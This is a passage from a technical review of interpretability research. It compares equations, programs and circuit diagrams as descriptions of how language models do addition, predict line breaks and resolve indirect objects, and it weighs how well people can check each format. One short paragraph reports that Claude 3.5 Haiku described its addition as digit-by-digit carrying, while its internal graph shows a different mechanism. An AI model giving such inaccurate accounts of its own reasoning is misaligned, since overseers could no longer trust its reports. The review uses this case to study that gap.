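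These tests show that the neurons matter where the rules predict, but not that the rules are complete. A stricter test would be to run the rules as a program, without the network, and count how often the two give the same answer. The rules would have to specify how strongly each neuron raises each logit, because that seems to determine where the model fails. The prompts it got wrong were covered by more neurons on average than the ones it got right, not fewer as Nikankin and colleagues had expected, but those neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller.

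The rules also developed differently from the trigonometric mechanism in small networks, which replaced memorized answers during training. Across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, the final rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. But the first copy they examined could already do arithmetic well, so an earlier mechanism may have existed before that point.

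### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph, a circuit diagram for a single prompt, to describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name. The researchers traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

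For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues published this as a diagram, but it can be condensed into a program:

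```
last   = table[a mod 10][b mod 10]           # 6 and 9 give 5
rough  = estimate(a, b)                      # about 92
answer = the number nearest to rough that ends in last
```

The program is correct whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. The program shows how accurate the rough path needs to be, which the diagram does not. It also oversimplifies the hard parts, since `estimate` stands for a large group of overlapping features, and the graph does not establish that the model combines the paths by choosing the nearest number.

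When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That program for addition is correct, but the graph contains none of its steps. A model's own description of its algorithm is therefore poor evidence of how it computes.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The helix and heuristics studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models does not fully explain their disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe what the networks do. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do modular addition by finding where several sets of candidate answers overlap, and they called this an algorithm. A set of rules that each favour some candidates works in a similar way. The difference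 is whether one formula generates all the sets or a researcher has to list them one by one.

The two accounts differ more substantially on the order of the steps. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of neurons, many of which map a pattern in the inputs directly to a set of answers. One could test this in GPT-J by inserting the helix for a different sum after layer 18 and checking whether the activations of the heuristic neurons in later layers change to match the new sum.

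The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how the accounts might fit together. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, and the lookup features describe how a model gets from two numbers to a property of their sum, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A table of digit pairs could move the answer to the right place on the circle with period 10 without computing any products of sines and cosines. If so, "Clock" would be the wrong name for the algorithm, even though the helix is real. This is only a possibility, because the lookup features were found in a different model. GPT-J's errors do not help distinguish the two algorithms, since the two-path program would also tend to be off by ten when it failed.

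Different models may also do addition in different ways. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. They suspect the difference comes from its MLPs, which multiply two signals together. A model such as Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit as a separate token, must have another step to combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, analyzed only numbers that form a single token.

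### When to break a line

Outside arithmetic, the most detailed geometric description of a mechanism in a production model is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit on the line, although it receives only tokens, without their character counts. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers had already found neurons that tracked line length in recurrent networks in the mid-2010s.

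In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin", with a space before it, would bring the line to 46, so the model writes it. The word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. To make this choice, the model needs the width of earlier lines, the length of the current line and the length of the next word.

#### A curve instead of a line

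Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. A straight line was therefore the wrong description of how the model stores the count, even though their initial linear fit explained 98.5% of the variance.

The curve gives the model two advantages. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need some very large vectors, while a winding curve keeps neighbouring counts apart at similar lengths. A curve can also be rotated by a matrix, and the model uses this to compare two counts. If the curve were a simple circle, with `θ(n)` for the angle of the count `n`, an attention head could compare the current count `i` with the line width `k` like this:

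```
score = cos( θ(k) - θ(i + d) )
```

The score is highest when `k` is `i + d`, meaning `d` characters remain. On a straight line, the score would be a multiple of `i · k`, which keeps growing instead of peaking at the end of the line of text.

The heads in the model do something very similar on the more complicated curve. Before the rotation, the vectors for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head applied its query and key matrices, the similarity was close to 1, and the best match was a width slightly larger than the count. The output of a single such head is ambiguous, since one of them produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets.

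In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It stores the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, a boundary drawn in three dimensions had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a place where a line break belongs against one where it does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word.

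#### Interventions and illusions

The researchers tested the account by altering the model's internal vectors. Removing the dimensions for the character count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the vector for 42 characters with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

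They also used the account to find inputs that disrupt the model's line breaks. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but some also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The few that were as disruptive mostly came from code, and pairs that received more attention from the heads tended to be more disruptive. As with the carry chains in Quirke and Barez's addition network, the description is more convincing because it helped the researchers find a specific weakness.

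The description is still not a complete program for breaking lines, because it omits how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, what it does when a word consists of several tokens, and how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths. The counting is also less elegant than the comparison. Heads in the first layer estimate the length of a line from its number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

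Gurnee and colleagues first searched for these quantities directly but made little progress, because they did not know which ones the model tracks. They found the geometry only after using an attribution graph to work out where to look. They describe the graph as true but needlessly complicated, and say the geometric description reduces this "complexity tax". They also warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and suits quantities that people already know how to measure, such as a count.

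### Descriptions written by a language model

One way to reduce the effort is to automate the work. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that traces a model's computation, sorts the parts involved into groups and has a language model describe each group. It tests the software on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which people had already interpreted graphs of the computation by hand. Each group gets one description of the inputs that drive it and another of the outputs it promotes. The language model writes up to 20 candidates, and the software keeps the one with the best score. *ADAG* scores descriptions written by people in the same way, so they can be compared directly with the automated ones.

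This is a better check than asking a model how it solved a problem, because the descriptions have to agree with measurements from inside the network. But the descriptions are labels in prose, so a reader cannot run them on a new question and compare the result with the model's answer, as Huang and colleagues did with the programs they extracted from small transformers.

The Dallas question shows what a program would add. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku first retrieves the state and then its capital. In code:

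```
answer = capital_of[ state_of["Dallas"] ]
```

The program implies that changing the intermediate value to California should change the answer to Sacramento, and the answer did change when the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California. But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the state. A program with a single line gives the right answer but leaves out the shortcut.

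### Is there a short program to find?

A short program may not exist for much of what language models do. The line of code for the Dallas question is short only because it refers to two tables. No rule generates the capitals of states, so a complete program would have to list them, along with the state of every city the model can locate. A large part of a language model's knowledge consists of facts like these.

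Even where a short rule exists, as for addition, the model may not follow it. Nikankin and colleagues needed thousands of neurons to account for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, and about 45% of the important neurons for one operation were not important for the others. A program that reproduced the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers would need much of this detail. Medical questions seem at least as complicated. In the graphs for several diagnoses, Lindsey and colleagues saw many rules of thumb operating in parallel, some medically sounder than others. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

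But some pieces of these models behave like short, reusable programs. The best-known example is the induction head, which performs the same lookup as the copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered. The heads that detect the end of a line are another, since the same rotation works for any line width and for other separators, such as double line breaks.

Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer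 9 more likely, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model answers 27.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact mechanisms and shallow rules of thumb coexist within one model, so it makes more sense to ask which of them handles a particular task than to classify the whole model. On that view, researchers could describe a language model's subroutines in code without having a program for the whole model. For addition, they would still lack the part that calls the subroutine, since Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognizes that a citation or a table requires addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

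## Are equations and programs easier to verify than circuit diagrams?

Researchers have published far more circuit diagrams than programs for language models. One of the best-known diagrams shows a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

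### What the indirect-object circuit asserts

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit contains 26 of them in seven groups. The main route is:

```
duplicate-token heads  -->  S-inhibition heads  -->  name-mover heads  -->  logits
(at the second "John")      (at the last word)       (at the last word)
```

The nodes and arrows represent the claim that these heads matter for the task and that each group acts through the next. The labels add claims about what each group does. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

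The other four groups complicate this account. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two "negative" name-mover heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Eight backup heads start moving names only when the regular name-mover heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues also state the algorithm in words. As code, it would be:

```
names    = all names so far                      # Mary, John, John
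repeated = names that occur more than once       # John
answer   = the name that is not in repeated      # Mary
```

### Testing the arrows

Ablating a head shows whether it matters, but not which later part of the network it works through. To test a single arrow in the diagram, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names, none repeated, and record every head's output. They then rerun the original sentence but send the receiving part the chosen head's output from the second sentence, while all other heads on the way keep their original outputs. Everything after the receiving part is computed as usual. If the right name's lead over the wrong one shrinks, the arrow matters.

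They worked backwards from the logits. They first found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that greatly increased the right name's lead, and called these name-mover heads. They then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that strongly affected where the name-mover heads attend, and called these S-inhibition heads.

The researchers had to test the heads' labels in separate experiments, because path patching doesn't establish what a head does. For example, they applied a name-mover head's matrices directly to the vectors of single names. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

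In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The hypothesis must specify which features of the input each node depends on. The test then replaces each node's output with its output on a random other input that shares those features, throughout the network at once. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not hurt performance. For example, if the duplicate-token heads encode only the position of the first "John", one could replace their output with their output on any sentence whose repeated name first appears in the same position.

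One of Wang and colleagues' experiments follows the same logic, though they did not scrub the whole circuit. When they made the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads carry a false position for the repeated name, the drop in the correct name's lead was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position and hardly any information about its identity.

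Causal scrubbing cannot penalize a vague hypothesis. If a hypothesis allows a node to depend on the entire input, no other input qualifies as a replacement, and the node passes automatically.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the whole circuit, the researchers ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used averages because setting outputs to zero had given noisy results. They then measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 in the full model, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

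| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit perform as well as the full model? | It kept 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | If one removes the same heads from both, do they still perform alike? | Usually, but in the worst case they differed by 87% of the original logit difference |
| Minimality | Does every head contribute? | Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% in some test |

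"Faithfulness" here only compares performance, so its meaning is narrower than elsewhere. High faithfulness was easy to achieve. A smaller circuit scored about as well even though it left out the backup and negative heads, which the model can use.

The completeness test exposed that omission. When the researchers removed all the regular name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without backup heads cannot recover this way. The full circuit passed when heads were removed at random or one group at a time, but a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

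The diagram also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task after losing almost any single MLP, but not after losing all the MLPs beyond the first layer together. The MLPs were still running when the researchers tested the circuit, so the 87% score is for the 26 heads and the MLPs combined.

The figures also depend on comparing only two names. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's errors, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts any word other than the right name as an error. The circuit explains how the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

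### Five points of comparison

| | Circuit diagram | Equation account | Program account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one run it without the network? | No | Yes, once its constants are known | Yes, if every operation has a definition |
| Does it predict new inputs and lengths? | Not by itself | New inputs, usually in a fixed format | Both, if the code is general |
| Does it say where each step happens? | Yes | Only where a formula names a part of the network | Only if its lines refer to parts of the network |
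| How does one measure its error? | Performance kept after ablating the rest | Fraction of variance explained, or loss after substitution | Match accuracy |
| Can one build a proof on it? | Not on the arrows alone | Yes, in small networks | Yes, but applying the result to the network requires a further bound |

#### Running the description

The first row affects how one should read all the scores. Wang and colleagues ran their circuit with GPT-2's own weights, so it would have kept 87% of the logit difference even if they had labeled all 26 heads wrongly. The score therefore measures the choice of heads, not the explanation of what they do. A program runs without those weights, so a match accuracy of 87% would be evidence for its steps as well as for the choice of parts.

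A circuit or program can get a higher faithfulness score just by being larger. A circuit that includes every head is perfectly faithful, and so is a program that lists the network's answer to every input. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the size of the description.

#### Predicting new inputs

The three-line program for the indirect-object circuit has no answer if both names occur twice, because no unrepeated name is left. This gives a prediction about the model that the circuit diagram's arrows do not. Wang and colleagues tested it by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

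The prediction was only partly right. The program correctly predicted a weakness in the model, but the model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time on inputs where the program returns nothing. The program is therefore incomplete, and it was specific enough for the experiment to show this. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, a behavior their analysis does not cover.

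#### Saying where a step happens

Circuit diagrams are most useful for checking where in a network a computation happens. A formula for the logits can be accurate even when researchers are wrong about which layer performs the computation, as in the dispute over whether attention finishes adding the angles in modular addition. An arrow between two heads in a diagram represents a claim about location, which path patching tests directly. Anyone who wants to alter a behavior inside a network also needs to know where it arises.

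Researchers can also draw circuit diagrams for behavior that nobody can express as a short formula. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, that lead it to assign pronouns by gender stereotype. They used sentences about doctors, nurses and other professions, and kept only the ones the model got wrong because of bias. A compact equation for this behavior is hard to imagine, but their software could still rank the model's connections by how much they affected the answer.

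#### Measuring error and building proofs

A formula predicts a value for every logit, so a researcher can measure the error in each prediction. A researcher can list the inputs on which a program disagrees with its network and look for a pattern. A researcher can also list the inputs on which a circuit fails, but the result depends on what replaces the ablated parts.

A proof needs numbers or functions. When researchers tried to bound the accuracy of networks that combine group elements, the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% because it didn't specify the size of each neuron's effect. A circuit diagram specifies almost nothing that such a proof has to calculate. It could still help by identifying parts with little effect, for which crude worst-case bounds might be enough.

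### A diagram with exact functions is a program

A circuit diagram differs from a program in how much its author has specified, so a diagram can be turned into a program by adding detail. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as a graph in which every node after the inputs has a function that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it. A circuit diagram with such a function at each of these nodes would fit this definition, and a computer could run it.

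The indirect-object circuit is somewhere in between. Its labels describe functions in words, but the circuit can't be run without the network, because a label like "steers attention away from John" doesn't give the size of the effect. A complete description would also need to include how the S-inhibition heads change the attention scores and what the MLPs contribute.

Programs can also have gaps. Huang and colleagues extracted a program for nested brackets from a small transformer, but its decisive line calls a learned function with no readable definition. Like a diagram, that line shows only that certain values go in and others come out.

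Huang and colleagues also point out that the nodes of a circuit are usually whole heads or MLPs, and that a single node can combine many variables that their programs keep separate. If a head averages both tokens and positions, for example, a diagram with one node for the head cannot show that only one of these averages matters. But a diagram with a node for each variable would not have this problem.

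### Do circuits depend on input templates?

Huang and colleagues' strongest claim for programs is that they hold for inputs of every length, while circuits apply only to particular lengths and templates. Their example is the string-copying network, which has to find the earlier occurrence of the current letter anywhere in the string. For a string of 50 letters, a diagram over positions would need arrows from all 50 positions, though only one matters for any given input. The program replaces these arrows with a single `aggregate`, which also works for 150 letters.

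Leaving positions out of the diagram could avoid this, but Haklay and colleagues show that it leads to errors. Most automatic methods leave positions out by deciding once whether a connection belongs in the circuit and applying that decision at every position. If a connection has an effect of +5 at one position and -5 at another, the effects sum to zero and the method discards the connection. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections with and without such cancellation, and about 17% of the top 1% differed. When they used the same ranking method on different samples of sentences, only about 4% differed.

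Their solution is a schema, which divides each input into labelled spans. The label "subject" might cover "war" in one sentence and the two words "Black Plague" in another. The arrows of the diagram then connect spans instead of numbered positions, so the sentences can have different lengths. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them to the sentences. On three tasks, the resulting circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position.

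The schemas can miss distinctions that affect the network's answer. In one task, the network has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. Without information about the network, the language model put all four digits of the first year into one span. After the researchers gave it a list of the tokens that affected the answer most, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human expert had done.

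This work weakens the claim about length, because a diagram over spans can cover sentences of different lengths. But it supports the claim about templates, because all the sentences must contain the same spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues say they cannot evaluate sentences with different span orders together.

A deeper limitation is that a schema can contain the most important part of the algorithm, so that the diagram shows only what happens afterwards. In the copying task, a schema could label one span "the earlier occurrence of the current letter" and the next "the letter to copy", and the diagram would then need only a few arrows for strings of any length. But someone would have to find the matching letter before applying those labels, and that search is the step that the network's attention heads perform. The indirect-object circuit has a similar problem, because its positions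 have labels such as "second occurrence of the subject". In a program, the search is a line of code that one can test.

So far, though, Huang and colleagues have demonstrated this advantage only on small transformers, each trained on a single task. Haklay and colleagues found their circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, which were trained on ordinary text.

### One network, many algorithms

An equation, program or circuit diagram can match a network's outputs without describing the steps the network uses to produce them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

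Consider the task called XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

```
either = x OR y                 only_x = x AND NOT y
both   = x AND y                only_y = y AND NOT x
output = either AND NOT both    output = only_x OR only_y
```

On the input 1, 1, the algorithm on the left gives 0, because `both` is 1. Replacing `both` with 0, its value for the input 1, 0, changes the output to 1. A researcher who thinks a neuron stores `both` can test this with an interchange intervention, like those used to train the InterpBench networks, and check whether the network's output also changes to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

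More than one algorithm can pass this test, even though it is much stricter than comparing outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed every test. They found 159 perfect mappings when they counted the different sets of neurons that could store the variables.

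They then tried the opposite order, finding a circuit first and interpreting it afterwards. In the same network, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly by itself. An interpretation assigns a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

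Starting with an algorithm therefore left fewer candidates, which is some support for writing the program first. But the two searches count different things, and 3,700 candidates are still far too many. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. Apart from some added noise, it has only four different inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail.

Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had significantly fewer explanations, though the decrease stopped after four operations. This suggests that networks trained on more operations might be less ambiguous. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were also only three neurons wide, so the result doesn't show whether language models have the same problem. The researchers argue that anyone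 who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to demonstrate it.

### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in these tests simply assigned neurons to variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different internal values, and that each possible output has some internal state that produces it.

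A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose that a neuron receives two bits, `x` and `y`, and stores `x + 2y`:

| x | y | Stored value | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron computes neither AND nor XOR, but it takes a different value for each input. One mapping could translate 1 and 2 as "XOR is true" and 0 and 3 as "XOR is false", and another could read AND from the same neuron. A sufficiently flexible mapping can always recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. The match then succeeds because of the mapping rather than the network.

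Sutter and colleagues confirmed this experimentally by training flexible mappings between language models with random weights and an algorithm for the indirect-object task. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also obtained near-perfect matches for the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training.

The obvious remedy is to permit only linear mappings. In the example, a linear mapping followed by a single cut-off could still read AND, with the cut-off at 2.5, but could not read XOR. However, this rule could also reject correct accounts of networks that store information in nonlinear ways. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix for numbers in GPT-J among other cases, and the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be another. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and the researchers say that there is no principled way to decide how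 complex a mapping may be.

The complexity of the mapping may be informative. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. A program that needs only a simple mapping should therefore be more convincing than one that needs a large network to translate its variables.

Equations have an advantage here because they are often published with their mapping to the network. The trigonometric account of modular addition specifies which waves represent each number, so a reader can see how little freedom there was to make the account fit. Translations into D-RASP also restrict the mapping. Huang and colleagues prove that the network's residual stream at every layer is a linear function of the variables in the full translation. When they later replace a learned function with a simple primitive, they adjust the result with a single matrix. The objection is stronger against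 a program that someone wrote from scratch and then matched to a network by training a mapping.

### Choosing between descriptions that fit

Some researchers have responded to these results by accepting that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On this view, two programs that both predict a network's behavior and show how to change it are equally good. This view may be enough for practical purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a program describes the steps the network actually takes.

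If uniqueness does matter, choosing the simplest description does not guarantee it. Méloux and colleagues found that this rule left more than one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They would rather add requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network or giving causal evidence that the omitted parts do not matter. The completeness test for the indirect-object circuit is a step toward such requirements.

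Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine simplicity with fit in a criterion they call being hard to vary. It gives an explanation a score:

```
score = log(probability of the observed data, given the explanation) - complexity
```

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises its score, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. For example, a programmer could add a special case for an input that the program gets wrong, but this lowers the score if the added complexity outweighs the improvement in fit.

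This criterion is easier to apply to programs and equations than to diagrams, because they have a definite length. The size of a diagram would probably be measured by counting its nodes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that this gives simple and complicated parts the same weight. A program's length, however, depends on its language. In D-RASP, "attend to the preceding position" is one short expression because the library contains it. With a different library, the same mechanism could take many lines, and a rival program might be shorter.

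#### Checking each step against axioms

In 2024, Palumbo and colleagues proposed axioms for a valid interpretation of a network, taking the idea from the analysis of computer programs. The interpretation must divide the network into steps. Each step must give approximately the same values as the corresponding part of the network, and replacing that part with the step must leave the output nearly unchanged. These requirements apply both to each step alone and to all the steps up to a given point, so they can detect small errors that accumulate. The researchers tested the axioms on a transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a list of two-part conditions can all be true together.

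Programs and equations can meet these requirements, but a circuit diagram without functions cannot, because it contains nothing to put in place of the network's parts. This is one of the clearer reasons to consider programs and equations easier to check. But the axioms also need a translation between the network's values and the description's, and they leave open how flexible that translation may be.

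#### Comparing networks instead of descriptions

Sun and Toneva test only whether two networks share an algorithm, so they avoid choosing a description of it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they create more implementations of a network's algorithm by changing parts of the network that do not affect its behavior. They then test whether the internal values of these variants are closer to the original network's values than to the other network's. A score near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the two networks.

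The researchers first tested the method on networks built from known RASP programs, then applied it to the indirect-object task. Earlier studies of circuits had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one mechanism, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The method's scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could work out a program for a small model and then test whether a larger one uses the same algorithm. In this case, an explanation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would also apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

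The method still depends on circuit diagrams, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely change. Its agreement with the earlier studies is therefore not fully independent. Sun and Toneva also measure similarity with linear transformations, so networks that store the same variables in differently curved shapes might appear to use different algorithms. The 160-million- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models were exceptions to the pattern. Each resembled one of the GPT-2 models more than expected, and they could only guess that the models' name-mover heads have something in common.

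## Do people understand and check equations and code better than diagrams?

A machine can sometimes check a description that a person cannot, because the machine only needs every operation to be defined, while a person has to work out what the description implies and notice when it is wrong. When a solver found an input on which Lee and colleagues' counting program gives the wrong number, the researchers could read the code and see why. A computer can run their program for listing tokens by frequency just as easily, but it has more than 2,000 lines, and the researchers never recovered its full algorithm.

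No published experiment appears to have compared how well readers understand the same neural mechanism when it is shown as an equation, a program and a circuit diagram. Barez and colleagues point out that studies with people are usually expensive. The results of such studies also depend on who takes part, since an explanation that interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

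The evidence about formats is therefore indirect, but one study of machine-learning explanations gives reason for caution about simple formulas. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change a model's inputs and see how its predictions and the explanations changed, then had to predict its output on new examples. They did only slightly better than random guessing, and the explanations did not help. This was true even for linear models, which add up one weight per word and which many researchers consider inherently interpretable.

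### Flowcharts and code

Most experiments that compare diagrams with text come from programming. A flowchart shows a program's steps as boxes and their order as arrows. Each box contains an operation, unlike most nodes in a circuit diagram, so a flowchart is closer to a circuit diagram with a function written at every node.

In *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (1977), Shneiderman and colleagues tested whether detailed flowcharts help people write, understand, debug and modify programs. They found no statistically significant difference between groups with and without flowcharts. Shneiderman adds in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (1982) that the participants were undergraduates who programmed in Fortran. In the tests of understanding, debugging and modification, the participants also had the program itself. The flowcharts had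 about one box per statement, which made them longer than the programs, yet they left out declarations and comments. He concluded that such a flowchart merely recodes the program and offers little additional help.

By contrast, Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, found that flowcharts helped students understand algorithms considerably better than pseudocode did, even for the simplest of the three algorithms tested. All three consisted of conditional logic (if this, do that). He ran the test because students in his data structures course overwhelmingly preferred flowcharts, and he wanted to know whether they also understood them better. According to a summary on the blog Modeling Languages, students spent less time looking at the flowcharts than at the pseudocode while they answered questions, and the difference grew with the algorithm's complexity. Scanlan thought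 that flaws in earlier research might have hidden this advantage.

Shneiderman and colleagues added a flowchart to a program that participants could already read, whereas Scanlan compared a flowchart with pseudocode. People may ignore extra material. In a later experiment by Shneiderman, few students used it until the experimenters reminded them that it would be useful.

The choice of algorithms probably mattered too. Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, objected that none of Scanlan's three algorithms contained a loop, so the experiment covered only part of what real programs do. Nested conditions suit a flowchart because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the others. A standard transformer has no branches of this kind, since every head and MLP runs on every input, so Scanlan's result may not carry over to circuit diagrams.

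Shneiderman's 1982 experiments suggest that the content of a description can matter more than its format. In one, 57 students answered questions about a 223-line Pascal program that maintains lists. All of them had the program and a summary of its commands. One group also had a page and a half of pseudocode, another had a diagram of the four arrays that store the program's data, and a third had no extra material. The diagram group had the highest average score on every question, including those about the program's procedures. The pseudocode group did not do significantly better than the group with no extra material.

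The diagram's better result may not be due to its format, because the diagram and the pseudocode contained different information. A second experiment therefore presented information about the data and information about the order of the steps, each as both text and graphics. Information about the data helped more in either format. If the same is true of neural networks, a reader may gain more from learning what a vector stores, such as a character count on a curve, than from a list or drawing of the parts it passes through.

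The format may also affect how much detail authors include. *Flowcharts versus program design languages* describes an experiment that compared flowcharts with a structured form of pseudocode for writing designs rather than reading them. It reports that designers who used the pseudocode produced significantly better designs with more detail about the procedure, while those who drew flowcharts abbreviated more to save space.

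### When a diagram saves search

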